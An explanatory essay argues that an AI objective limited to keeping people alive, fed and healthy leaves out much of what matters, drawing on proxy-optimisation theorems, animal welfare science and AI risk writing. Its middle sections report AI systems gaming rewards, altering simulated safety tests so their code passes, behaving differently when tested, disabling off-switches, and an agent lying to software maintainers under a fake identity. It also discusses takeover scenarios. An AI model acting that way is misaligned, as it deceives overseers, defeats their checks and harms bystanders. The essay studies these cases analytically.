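# Why keeping humans alive and fed is a dangerously thin objective

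## What does it mean to make an AI responsible for keeping people alive and fed?

Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Part of the work is deciding what a powerful system should aim at, and one answer that seems modest is to keep people alive, fed and healthy. People who keep animals have often worked to a similar standard, and animal welfare researchers have written a good deal about what it leaves out.

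In a hypothetical town of fifty thousand people, an AI system runs the farms, clinics, housing and police. Its designers score it on four figures: deaths per year, the share of residents who get enough to eat, the rate of untreated illness, and children's growth. All four are the best any town has recorded. The system plans each resident's meals, sets their hours of sleep, picks their home and neighbours, and finds tumours before symptoms appear. The residents decide none of this. They have no elections, no jobs in which poor work would matter, and no way to ask for something else. Some may be cheerful, while others may be bored, lonely or in despair, but the four figures are the same as long as the despair doesn't make them ill or kill them.

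The case is worrying even if the residents are not miserable, because the system would score just as well if they were, and nothing in its instructions would lead it to find out whether they were.

An AI system's *objective* is whatever people built, trained or told it to bring about, and against which they score its success. The town's system has survival, nourishment and health as its objective. The four figures are *proxies*, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about. A proxy can fail even where the objective is sound, as when a hospital counts appointments in order to track health. The town has a different trouble. Its figures track survival and health rather well, and the fault lies in how little the objective covers. A *thin objective* is one that names so few parts of a good life that a bad life can score full marks. (If the designers wanted good lives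 and settled for healthy ones, then the whole objective is itself a proxy, and a poor one.)

Whether an objective is thin depends partly on the job. "Get enough food to every household" is a good objective for a system that schedules delivery trucks, because other people and institutions look after the rest of life. It is a thin objective for a system that also runs the rest of life.

The town's score leaves out most of *human flourishing*, a life going well as a whole, which includes health, feeling, relationships, purpose and self-direction. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, takes a similar list from psychology: health of body and mind, satisfaction with one's life, a sense of purpose, good character and close ties with others. It also sorts philosophical theories of well-being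 into four families. Hedonic theories equate well-being with pleasant experience and satisfaction, so the town may be fine or dreadful depending on how the residents feel. Conative theories judge well-being by whether people get what they want, and nobody has asked the residents what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they desire them. The list often includes autonomy and accomplishment, so the town does badly here even if everyone is cheerful. It also does badly on perfectionist theories, which hold that a good life consists in exercising human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. None of the four families treats survival and health as enough for well-being.

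### Where thin objectives come from

Hardly anyone proposes to run a society just to keep people alive and fed. That objective tends to be adopted for other reasons, one of which is that survival is easy to measure. A death is an event with a date, so two clerks who count deaths will usually reach the same number, which is not true of purpose or friendship. Laukkonen and colleagues see the same bias in AI safety work, where avoiding harm is easier to measure than promoting good, and easier to justify to people who hold different values. HarmBench, a standard safety test, covers 510 harmful behaviours, while tests for good outcomes are only beginning to appear. The researchers call the result a "floor without ceiling", because a model can satisfy every safety constraint and still fall short in ways that cause slow, hard-to-measure damage.

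They don't object to keeping people alive and fed as a minimum, which they think any more ambitious aim will need. The safety work they describe also covers privacy, bias and manipulation. But if designers kept favoring what people can count and agree on, they would presumably end up close to the town's four figures.

Some available systems already have objectives close to this. *Will You Be AI’s Pet?* (Jones, 2026), a lecture at Gresham College in London, describes strong commercial and research interest in technology that lets older people stay in their homes under continuous monitoring. Sensors track movement, detect falls, infer routines and trigger an intervention when something looks wrong. Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, acknowledges the appeal, especially to anyone with ageing parents. But if the system checks only for falls and broken routines, a lonely week without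 either counts as a good week. His team worked with older adults on an alternative that gave occupants data about how they used their homes, in the form of heatmaps, physical objects and AI-generated stories, and left them to interpret it.

Thin objectives also come from the way people talk about catastrophe. Everyone wants to rule out extinction, so "not extinct" easily becomes the test of whether an AI is safe. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) mockingly describes the project of making a superintelligent machine friendly as the problem of ensuring that AI "does not eat us". The town passes that test easily. The label is a caricature, which Sparrow says he uses for dramatic effect. In his fuller statement of the problem, the machine must stay sympathetic to humanity and serve, or at least take account of, people's interests, which requires much more than keeping them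 alive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, do not treat survival as success either. On the book's website, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* considers an AI that values humans as relics. Such an AI might keep preserved brains or a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged, but neither would keep anyone "alive and well". Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider even the most plausible story they can offer in which humans go on living a happy ending. In that story, distant aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital people in a kind of zoo.

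A companion page, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, addresses the hope that AI would keep humans around as people kept horses after cars arrived. The horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, and the remaining horses survived because they were still useful or because particular people loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, and that one built in a race would be unlikely to care about people even slightly. On their view, even a thin objective is more than we should expect to get. Anyone less pessimistic has to ask how an AI would treat the people it kept.

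### People as pets

Some people have answered that humans might do well as pets. The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, who said in 1970 of a future in which computers have taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow, who opens his paper with this remark, objects to the owner's power, because he thinks even a kind owner's pet is unfree.

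The remark was originally a warning. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, places it just after a passage on computers that run a nation's economy or its nuclear defences. Darrach writes that such a machine could destroy the social order or humanity itself if it ever ranked its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky adds that people might never regain control and would then survive only as long as the machines allowed it. Even the lucky outcome, in which people become pets, is part of this disaster. It is hard to know how seriously Minsky meant the remark. In the same article, he predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky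 in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and to check whether he meant them.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was more cheerful about the idea. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports that the thought of machines in charge had once frightened him, but he had come to find it comforting. He reasoned that machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports that he told the same conference that people want to be "the family pet", and that with this future in mind he had started giving his own dog filet steak and chicken every night. He was probably half joking, but it is telling that he improved the dog's food when he set out to treat a pet as he would want to be treated.

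Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, has used the image as a warning. Snyder quotes him saying that superintelligent machines would treat humans like "pet Labradors". By 2026 he sounded more resigned. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted to make sure humans are "along for the ride", and added, "We're at least there." He did not think humans could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. When Patel pointed out that humans don't try to expand the range of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans have at least made protected zones for them. He hopes for much more than a reserve, and said that an AI curious about the universe would find it more interesting to see humanity grow and prosper than to eliminate it. But the exchange shows how mere survival starts to look like an achievement once someone has given up on control.

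Jones makes the comparison most carefully in his lecture. He says his two dogs, Molly and Pippa, live extraordinarily good lives, with good food they don't have to hunt for, healthcare they don't pay for, toys, affection and a secure, stable home. Their ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. Some of those wolves lingered near human campfires for the warmth and scraps, and over generations they exchanged freedom for security. In the human equivalent, which he calls a "Dog AI Life", groceries are ordered automatically, health risks are caught before any symptom appears, and algorithms keep each person stimulated and socially connected. In return, people stop providing for themselves, have fewer choices and grow more dependent.

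He uses other animals to describe other futures. A cat lives alongside people but can leave, refuse or ignore them. A reptile has choices within boundaries that someone else designed. A caged bird is safe but has abilities it has no room to use. A fish lives in a wholly engineered world and stays healthy only until something goes wrong with the tank.

Jones's dogs are a harder case than Minsky's pets because the dogs are happy. Jones already gives them more than a thin objective contains, since they don't need toys and affection to survive. But he thinks a human in their position would lose control of their own life. An objective confined to survival and health could therefore leave out how a life feels to the person living it and how much of that life the person directs, and one might be missing without the other.

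### Animal welfare science

Animal welfare science studies how an animal's life goes for the animal itself. *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* notes that researchers have not settled on one definition of welfare. The two most widespread approaches are the Five Freedoms, a list that the UK's Farm Animal Welfare Council formalised in 1979, and the Five Domains Model, which infers an animal's mental state from its nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions. *Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) reports that the field once relied chiefly on *biological functioning*, meaning health, growth, reproduction and survival, and has since moved toward what animals experience. An *affective state* is a pleasant or unpleasant feeling or mood, such as pain, boredom or comfort. *Agency* is the capacity to act on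 one's own motives and affect what happens as a result. It requires *choice*, having options that lead to different results, and *control*, being able to bring about a result predictably. Pacing up and down a barren pen is behaviour, but it may be a sign that the animal has very little agency.

Littlewood and colleagues also separate *care*, which a keeper provides, from *welfare*, which they understand as how the animal experiences its life as a result. Good welfare needs good care, but good care does not guarantee it. An inspector who sees an empty trough can infer that the animals may be thirsty now or soon. To learn that a particular animal is thirsty, the inspector has to look at the animal, which may be searching for water or may have skin that is slow to spring back after a pinch. People easily lose sight of this distinction. An organisation may write a list of things to provide with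 the animals' experience in mind, but as staff leave and others revise the list, it can turn into a checklist that nobody connects with any experience.

In the town, the numbers of meals served and check-ups completed measure the care provided. The designers also track outcomes for the residents themselves, through the death rate and the children's growth, but these cover only biological functioning. The designers don't record how anyone feels, and the residents have almost no agency to record.

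### The argument from kept animals

The reason for expecting animal welfare science to bear on AI at all is an argument by analogy:

1. Keepers of animals first measured survival and health.
2. Those measures missed much of what mattered to the animals.
3. People under a powerful AI would resemble kept animals in the relevant ways.
4. So an objective confined to survival and health would miss much of what matters to people.

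"The relevant ways" in (3) are mostly features of the situation. A far more capable party controls food, space and medical treatment, the other party cannot easily leave, and the arrangement's success is judged by a measure that the other party did not choose. The argument requires that whatever made survival and health poor guides to how well an animal lives would also make them poor guides for humans, even if people don't want what dogs or hens want.

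An analogy like this supports its conclusion more strongly the closer the likeness is, but it cannot prove it. The conclusion is also fairly modest. Survival and health stay in the objective, because a dead or starving person has little chance of flourishing. Someone could also accept all four lines without knowing what else the objective should include or how an AI system would measure it.

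## Why would leaving things out of the objective do harm?

An AI system can damage things its objective leaves out when it controls what those things depend on. The town's system has no instructions about friendship, but it sets the residents' hours of sleep and picks their homes and neighbours, and friendship depends on all of these. If an early night lowers a resident's risk of illness even slightly, the system does better on its objective by ruling out an evening with friends, because the objective gives friendship no weight.

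In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. He compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. As he puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives a domestic example in which someone asks a robot for a high-protein dinner and the robot cooks the cat because there is no meat in the house.

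The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its designers never intended. The town's system might prevent accidents by confining everyone to bed, or cut deaths per year by discouraging births, so that eventually there are fewer people to die. It might also change the residents to suit the measure. Designers would probably notice if everyone were confined to bed, but they could more easily miss a gradual loss of friendships in a town that otherwise runs as planned.

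### The model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an omission of this kind makes people worse off than before. In its model, a person builds a robot to improve the world. L numbers describe the world, one for each attribute the person cares about, and the person's *true utility* rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

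The person cannot write everything down, so they give the robot a *proxy utility* that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible, without aiming to reduce the attributes left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum there. As long as one is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the robot has not finished.

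This need not be a disaster, since the unnamed attributes might matter little or have comfortable minimums. But a further theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually bring true utility down to a given level or below, however low that level is and whichever incomplete proxy the person chose. First, an unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the states that are both achievable with the available resources and better than the given level must form a compact set, which here means roughly that anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will either run out of resources or make things worse than that level. If compactness fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

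Diminishing returns are enough for compactness, under some technical assumptions. The more of an attribute there already is, the less utility another unit must add relative to the resources it uses, until it adds almost none. The attributes must also contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and increasing any of them must always use some resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. They score the system on revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes they score.

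### A steward with 100 units

A smaller example shows where the loss comes from. A steward divides 100 units of resources among the residents' survival, their company and their control over their own lives. True value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit given to one of them adds less than the one before. The steward's objective counts only survival. The table starts from an even split and moves units into survival. It also gives the total with natural logarithms in place of square roots.

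| Survival | Company | Control | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

If the value of each good is the square root of its units, moving from an even split to 60 units for survival lowers total value by only 0.6. Taking the last two units from company and control lowers it by 1.9, because survival gains 0.1 and the other two lose 2. A steward therefore does little damage by favoring survival moderately, but a great deal by giving it everything.

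The choice of curve is really a judgement about what health can make up for. On the square-root curve, a long life with no company and no control is still worth 10. On the logarithmic curve, no amount of health compensates for having none of either. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their unlimited loss a little differently, by letting the attribute itself keep falling. Here the units stop at zero and only their value keeps falling.)

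In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth finds their theorem too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if the minimums are low enough, and in practice they may not be. Starving people, for example, can gain a lot from a thin objective. If the town began in a famine, with 4 units reaching each of the three uses and the rest wasted, its total value would be 6. A steward who devoted all 100 units to survival would raise that to 10.

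The theorem assumes too much, because its compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a floor, such as the square-root one, and a proxy can plainly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. Some attribute left out of the objective must start above its minimum, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than the start. The even split meets this condition. Without any company, the best feasible state has 50 units each of survival and control and is worth 14.1, compared with 17.3 at the start. So a survival-only steward who takes over a fairly balanced town will eventually make it worse. Neth adds that such results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the decline begins.

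### When survival needs only part of the resources

Keeping people alive probably wouldn't use up everything a powerful AI has. Suppose an AI steward has 100 units of resources, and 60 keep everyone as healthy as medicine allows, with further units adding nothing to health. The steward has no instructions for the other 40. If it gives 20 to company and 20 to control, the survival score is the same as if it gives nothing to either, but the total value is 16.7 instead of 7.7.

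The steward's remaining aims will determine what happens to the other 40 units, so even a weak second aim could affect how people live more than the official objective does. A steward that also aims to save money will leave the units unspent, and one that also earns income for its owner will spend them on that. But if it gives even slight weight to whether the residents enjoy their lives, and has no competing use for the units, the residents could get all 40.

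I think a modest target would remove only part of the danger. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that Russell's claim about extreme values is not obviously true of a system that only needs to bring its variables to plausible levels. *AGI is likely to be cautious* goes further and argues that extremes are likely only if the AI knows its environment perfectly, which no real AI will. The steward might therefore avoid reckless plans. But if it is unsure whether 60 units will be enough next winter, it also has a reason to put the other 40 into reserves, spare clinics and guards. If its objective gives company no weight, even a tiny reduction in the risk of a death outweighs any amount of company.

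### Would a capable AI know what people meant?

An AI would probably know what people meant, but it can know this without acting on it. A current chatbot could easily explain what is wrong with the town. The town's system might accurately predict that residents will hate their bedtimes, and use the prediction only to stop them from staying up. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same distinction at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, saying that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things (quoted in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

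Understanding does help if the AI's objective is to do what people want, and Russell has proposed a design of this kind. Conn describes it as a game between a person and a robot that aims only to satisfy her but does not know what she wants. The robot learns by watching her, and treats her requests as fallible evidence of what she wants. Such a robot would have asked Midas whether he wanted his food and relatives turned to gold too. It would also have a reason to let a person switch it off, because her reaching for the switch suggests that its plan is bad. Russell and his colleagues showed that a robot with a fixed objective would disable the switch instead.

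I think this is the best answer to the Midas problem, but designers still have to build a system that actually has this aim. Neth doubts that learning someone's preferences is any easier than writing a good proxy for them.

### Training on human judgements

Developers train today's language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rather than giving them a one-line goal. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can mark down a cruel answer even if nobody has written a rule against cruelty, so their ratings contain far more information about human values than the town's four figures do. The ratings still leave things out. For example, a rater who reads one conversation cannot see whether the user has fewer friends a year later.

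In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that objectives learned from ratings or from a written constitution can fail in much the same way. They study objectives that are fixed in advance and depend only on outcomes. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises its reward, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

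Designers could patch that fault once they saw it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance. Their lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain is D/p bits, where p is the best chance a capable agent would have, on average, of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows with the gap between acceptable results and what an agent would achieve by pursuing a random goal. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least a million times D bits. Any particular safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective needs enough information to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

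The proof's weak point is its assumption about how values generalise. In the basic version, learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Human judgements generalise much more than that, since someone who condemns solitary confinement in one prison will probably condemn it in the next. The proof also assumes an agent that is very good at maximising its reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to models that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. I take the bound as a warning about fixed objectives, not as an estimate of how much feedback present models need.

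Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, described the problem in current systems in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. Field reports that Christiano and Hinton see RLHF as a temporary fix, because training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring. A score can reward the wrong thing without anyone intending it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an early case, in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

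Evaluations can also fail when a system knows it is being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is *reward-hacking* when it gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend, as the boat did. It is *reward-seeking* when it reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may decline to cheat on a programming test only because a grader would probably catch it. Similarly, a system might look after residents' friendships only while it expected someone to check, so adding friendship to the evaluation would not be enough.

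Christiano's main example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project to complete a challenge. When human maintainers stood in its way, it lied to them and used a fake identity to pressure them. The agent treated bystanders as obstacles to its task, but the test doesn't show that the reward used in training caused this, and a single test is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

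Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that better graders and fixes for reward hacks should work for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Limits on what the AI may change

If the harm comes from taking resources away from unnamed attributes, designers could forbid the robot from doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the robot holds every unnamed attribute constant, and its proxy correctly measures the value of the named ones, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The steward could then improve survival only with resources that were going to waste. But the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has managed to write down. Holding them constant would also preserve existing problems, such as loneliness in a town.

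Another approach is to keep changing the objective. The person names the attributes that currently matter most, lets the robot work, and then names new ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their corrections. They also combine the two approaches. If the person always names the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot leaves the others unchanged, the world ends up in the best feasible state. Our steward would keep moving units from the best-supplied use to the worst-supplied one until it reached the even split.

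Neth objects that this assumes people can measure every attribute and how much each one matters, when they turned to proxies because they couldn't. He prefers the looser rule of stopping when things get worse and then trying a better proxy. People then need only a sense of whether life is improving, but even that can be hard to get if the damage takes years to appear or has several possible causes.

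Designers can also limit how hard the AI pursues its objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that even with very little information about what people value, there is some objective and some degree of restraint that improves on the starting point. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof does not show how much restraint is right, and a restrained system provides fewer of the benefits that made people want a powerful one.

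### Would people survive at all?

All this assumes an AI that keeps people alive, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect. In the model's terms, they think survival itself will be among the unnamed attributes. They argue that an AI that does not care about people will use the resources people need to live, and that people will die even if it bears them no malice.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post from the same community of AI risk writers, predicts that humanity will probably survive but permanently lose control of its future. It argues by analogy with how people treat animals. The species that people now drive towards extinction are those that take substantial resources to preserve, and farm animals suffer because people extract something from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by mistreating them. Keeping them alive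 would take a tiny fraction of the matter and energy within its reach. Even slight goodwill would then be enough, just as most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were easy and safe. An AI might acquire that much goodwill from training on human writing.

Commenters questioned whether slight goodwill would be enough. One cited Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving Earth its sunlight might take as small a share of a superintelligence's wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, yet billionaires do not hand everyone a couple of dollars. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and a similar share of an AI's resources would be plenty. A third thought the balance very fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out and one that valued them a little more would share power. The post's author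 conceded that a stingy enough AI might let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data.

I don't think anyone can settle this by analogy, because it depends on what future AIs will care about and how much. But in the post's prediction, unlike in the town, people live as well as their small share of resources permits, much as the residents would if a slightly kind steward gave them the spare 40 units. An AI that picked up some goodwill from human writing would presumably also pick up some concern for happiness. People seem more likely to end up healthy but miserable if developers succeed in making an AI pursue what they reward and then reward it mainly for keeping people alive.

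Christiano thinks many people would probably die during or soon after an AI takeover. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano added that even if people survived, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". People could also lose their influence gradually, without a takeover.

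MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. The forum post *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives MacAskill's example, in which Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent of the best feasible future, so the product is 8 percent. Making survival certain would raise the product to 10 percent, while increasing Flourishing to 100 percent would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times larger. Increasing Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

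These figures are illustrative. MacAskill and Trammell would count a future in which everyone lived but their lives were nearly worthless as a failure at "Surviving", so the 80 percent is not a forecast that humans will avoid extinction. The large multiple also compares complete solutions, and a complete solution to Flourishing may be far out of reach. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may not be able to make much progress on Flourishing.

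## What do survival, growth and health fail to show?

The argument from kept animals depends on the claims that keepers first judged animals by survival, growth and health, and that those measures missed much of what mattered. The second claim needs more checking, because a measure can be incomplete without missing anything important.

### From thrift to the Five Freedoms

After the Second World War, British farmers moved growing numbers of hens, pigs and calves into crowded indoor units. Defenders of these units argued that the animals must be doing well because they showed *thrift*, meaning that they grew fast and the hens laid plenty of eggs. In 1965 the British Veterinary Association still defended thrift to a government committee as a moderately accurate index of welfare, according to *Bearing Witness*, Kirchhelle's (2021) biography of the campaigner Ruth Harrison.

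Harrison had attacked the idea a year earlier in *Animal Machines*, a bestseller that popularised the term "factory farming". In newspaper articles that accompanied the book, she complained that the industry acknowledged cruelty only "where profitability ceases". She thought antibiotics had broken any link there had been between output and welfare, because they kept animals productive in conditions that would otherwise have made them too ill to be worth feeding. She wrote that calves in darkened sheds gained weight quickly, while some went blind and many had pneumonia or damaged livers.

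The government responded by appointing a committee chaired by the zoologist Roger Brambell. The Brambell Report, published in December 1965, called welfare a "wide term that embraces both the physical and mental well-being of animals". The committee asked that every animal have at least enough room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. An animal that could do none of these things might still gain weight.

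Brambell (1967), in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, rejected the argument that continued productivity is decisive evidence that an animal is not suffering. He noted that active people often gain weight during enforced restraint, and would not see this as a sign that they were content or fit. His committee had also argued that when a creature is "wholly and continuously under control", the people in control must accept total responsibility for it.

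Not everyone who saw the new farms agreed. Kirchhelle describes how the writer Elspeth Huxley visited crated veal calves, found them glossy and bright-eyed, and concluded that they did not look unhappy. Brambell conceded that people judge animals by signs like these, and he asked researchers to find more precise ones. Well-fed calves look healthy, but at the time neither side had much better evidence than the animals' appearance.

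The report changed the definition of welfare faster than it changed farms. Officials at the agriculture ministry worried about efficiency and cheap imports, so they turned most of the recommendations into voluntary codes. The committee's list of movements had a longer life. The Farm Animal Welfare Council later developed it into the Five Freedoms, which Beausoleil, Swanson and colleagues (2023), in *Application of the Five Domains model to food chain management*, set out in full:

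1. freedom from hunger and thirst
2. freedom from discomfort
3. freedom from pain, injury or disease
4. freedom to express normal behaviour
5. freedom from fear and distress

Each of the five freedoms comes with advice on how to provide it. For the fourth, the freedom to express normal behaviour, the advice is to provide enough space, proper facilities and the company of the animal's own kind. Beausoleil and colleagues credit the list with getting regulators and companies to accept that restricting an animal's behaviour harms it, and with being short enough to remember. They also find two faults in it. The first is that no keeper can completely free an animal from hunger or fear, and some unpleasant feelings are essential to survival, since an animal that never felt thirsty would not drink. The second is that four of the five are freedoms from something, and an animal without pain or fear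 may still have nothing to enjoy. Later frameworks try to fill this gap.

### Function, feelings and nature

Once researchers accepted that thrift was not enough, they disagreed about what to add. In the 1980s most favored biological functioning, which they took to include being relatively free of stress, according to *Forensic Use of the Five Domains Model for Assessing Suffering*. *Alternative Practices in Organic Dairy Production and Effects on Animal Behavior* quotes the best-known definition from this period, in which Donald Broom (1986) defined welfare as an animal's state "as regards its attempts to cope with its environment". This covers much more than thrift. A hen that lays well but has high levels of stress hormones is struggling to cope, and a scientist can establish that without guessing what she feels.

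A second school thought that welfare depended only on feelings. Ian Duncan, one of its leading members, argued that health matters to an animal's welfare because of how illness feels. In his view, a small tumour that a hen can't feel has not yet harmed her welfare, but a healthy hen that lives in terror has poor welfare. The third school asked whether an animal could live according to its nature, in surroundings where it could behave as its ancestors did. Huxley had already objected that all farming is unnatural, and animals living naturally also face starvation and predators.

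In 1997 David Fraser and colleagues proposed that the three schools expressed three overlapping ethical concerns. If that is right, experiments alone can't decide between them, and Fraser later gave an example. A scientific committee of the European Union reviewed the research on pregnant sows in stalls too narrow to turn round in and found serious welfare problems even in the best stalls. A few years later, Australian scientists reviewed much the same research and concluded that stalls could meet a sow's needs. The European committee had given weight to frustration and thwarted behaviour, while the Australians relied mainly on health, productivity and the physiology of stress, so more data on litter sizes would not have settled their disagreement.

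The dispute has since eased. Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020) write in *The 2020 Five Domains Model* that the functioning and feelings schools accused each other of significant shortcomings, but that most researchers now treat bodily function and feeling as parts of one system. *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* dates this change to roughly the decade before its publication. Natural living remains what *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* calls a useful benchmark, because it helps people notice which behaviours a cage or pen prevents.

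Even if every feeling has a bodily cause, a keeper who weighs the animals and counts the dead may not detect that cause. Whether weight and death counts can identify bad lives is an empirical question.

### Well-fed monkeys and lame chickens

Harry Harlow's experiments at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1950s come closest to a direct test. Harlow took eight infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four infants could get milk only from the wire mother and four only from the cloth one. All eight spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. Those fed by the wire mother went to it to drink and then returned to the cloth one.

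In a further comparison, each infant had only one of the two mothers. Infants with a wire mother drank as much milk and gained as much weight as those with a cloth mother, and the only physical difference Harlow reported was their softer stools. In a strange room full of unfamiliar objects, an infant with its cloth mother clung to her for a while and then started to explore. An infant raised on wire stayed terrified even when its wire mother was there, a difference that measuring weight alone would have missed.

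Harlow's cloth mother gave infant monkeys something that milk didn't, but infants that had both still lacked most of what they needed. Monkeys that grew up with a cloth mother and no living companions mostly failed to mate normally, and several of the females that did have young ignored or attacked them. The experiments show that growth can be normal while almost everything else goes wrong. The groups were tiny and the deprivation extreme, so the results don't show how often weighing an infant would miss milder deprivation.

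Broilers, chickens raised for meat, show something similar on a very large scale. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, note that broilers' growth rose from 25 to 100 grams a day in fifty years. The researchers sent trained vets to 176 British flocks about three days before slaughter, when the birds were on average 40 days old, to score the walk of some 51,000 birds from 0 (completely normal) to 5 (unable to stand). Only 2.2 percent walked normally. Another 27.6 percent scored 3 or worse, a level at which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain, and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Farmers were already culling the lamest birds from these flocks.

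The survey also linked lameness to growth. Flocks walked better if they had more hours of darkness, when broilers eat little or nothing, and if they were fed whole wheat, which they digest slowly. They also walked better on dusty, broken feed pellets than on intact ones, probably because they ate less. Knowles and colleagues concluded that most changes that would help the birds' legs would also slow their growth. A farm manager paid by weight gain would therefore have a reason to reject them.

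A survey can't prove that growth causes lameness, and other evidence is mixed. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production, but it examined only birds that had died or that farmers had killed. Lameness rates also vary. One of the five companies in the British survey had 8.5 percent of its birds at score 3 or worse on the vets' first visits, while the other four had between 23 and 30 percent. *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens* reports that 19 percent of birds in Norwegian flocks had an obvious abnormality or worse at about 29 days.

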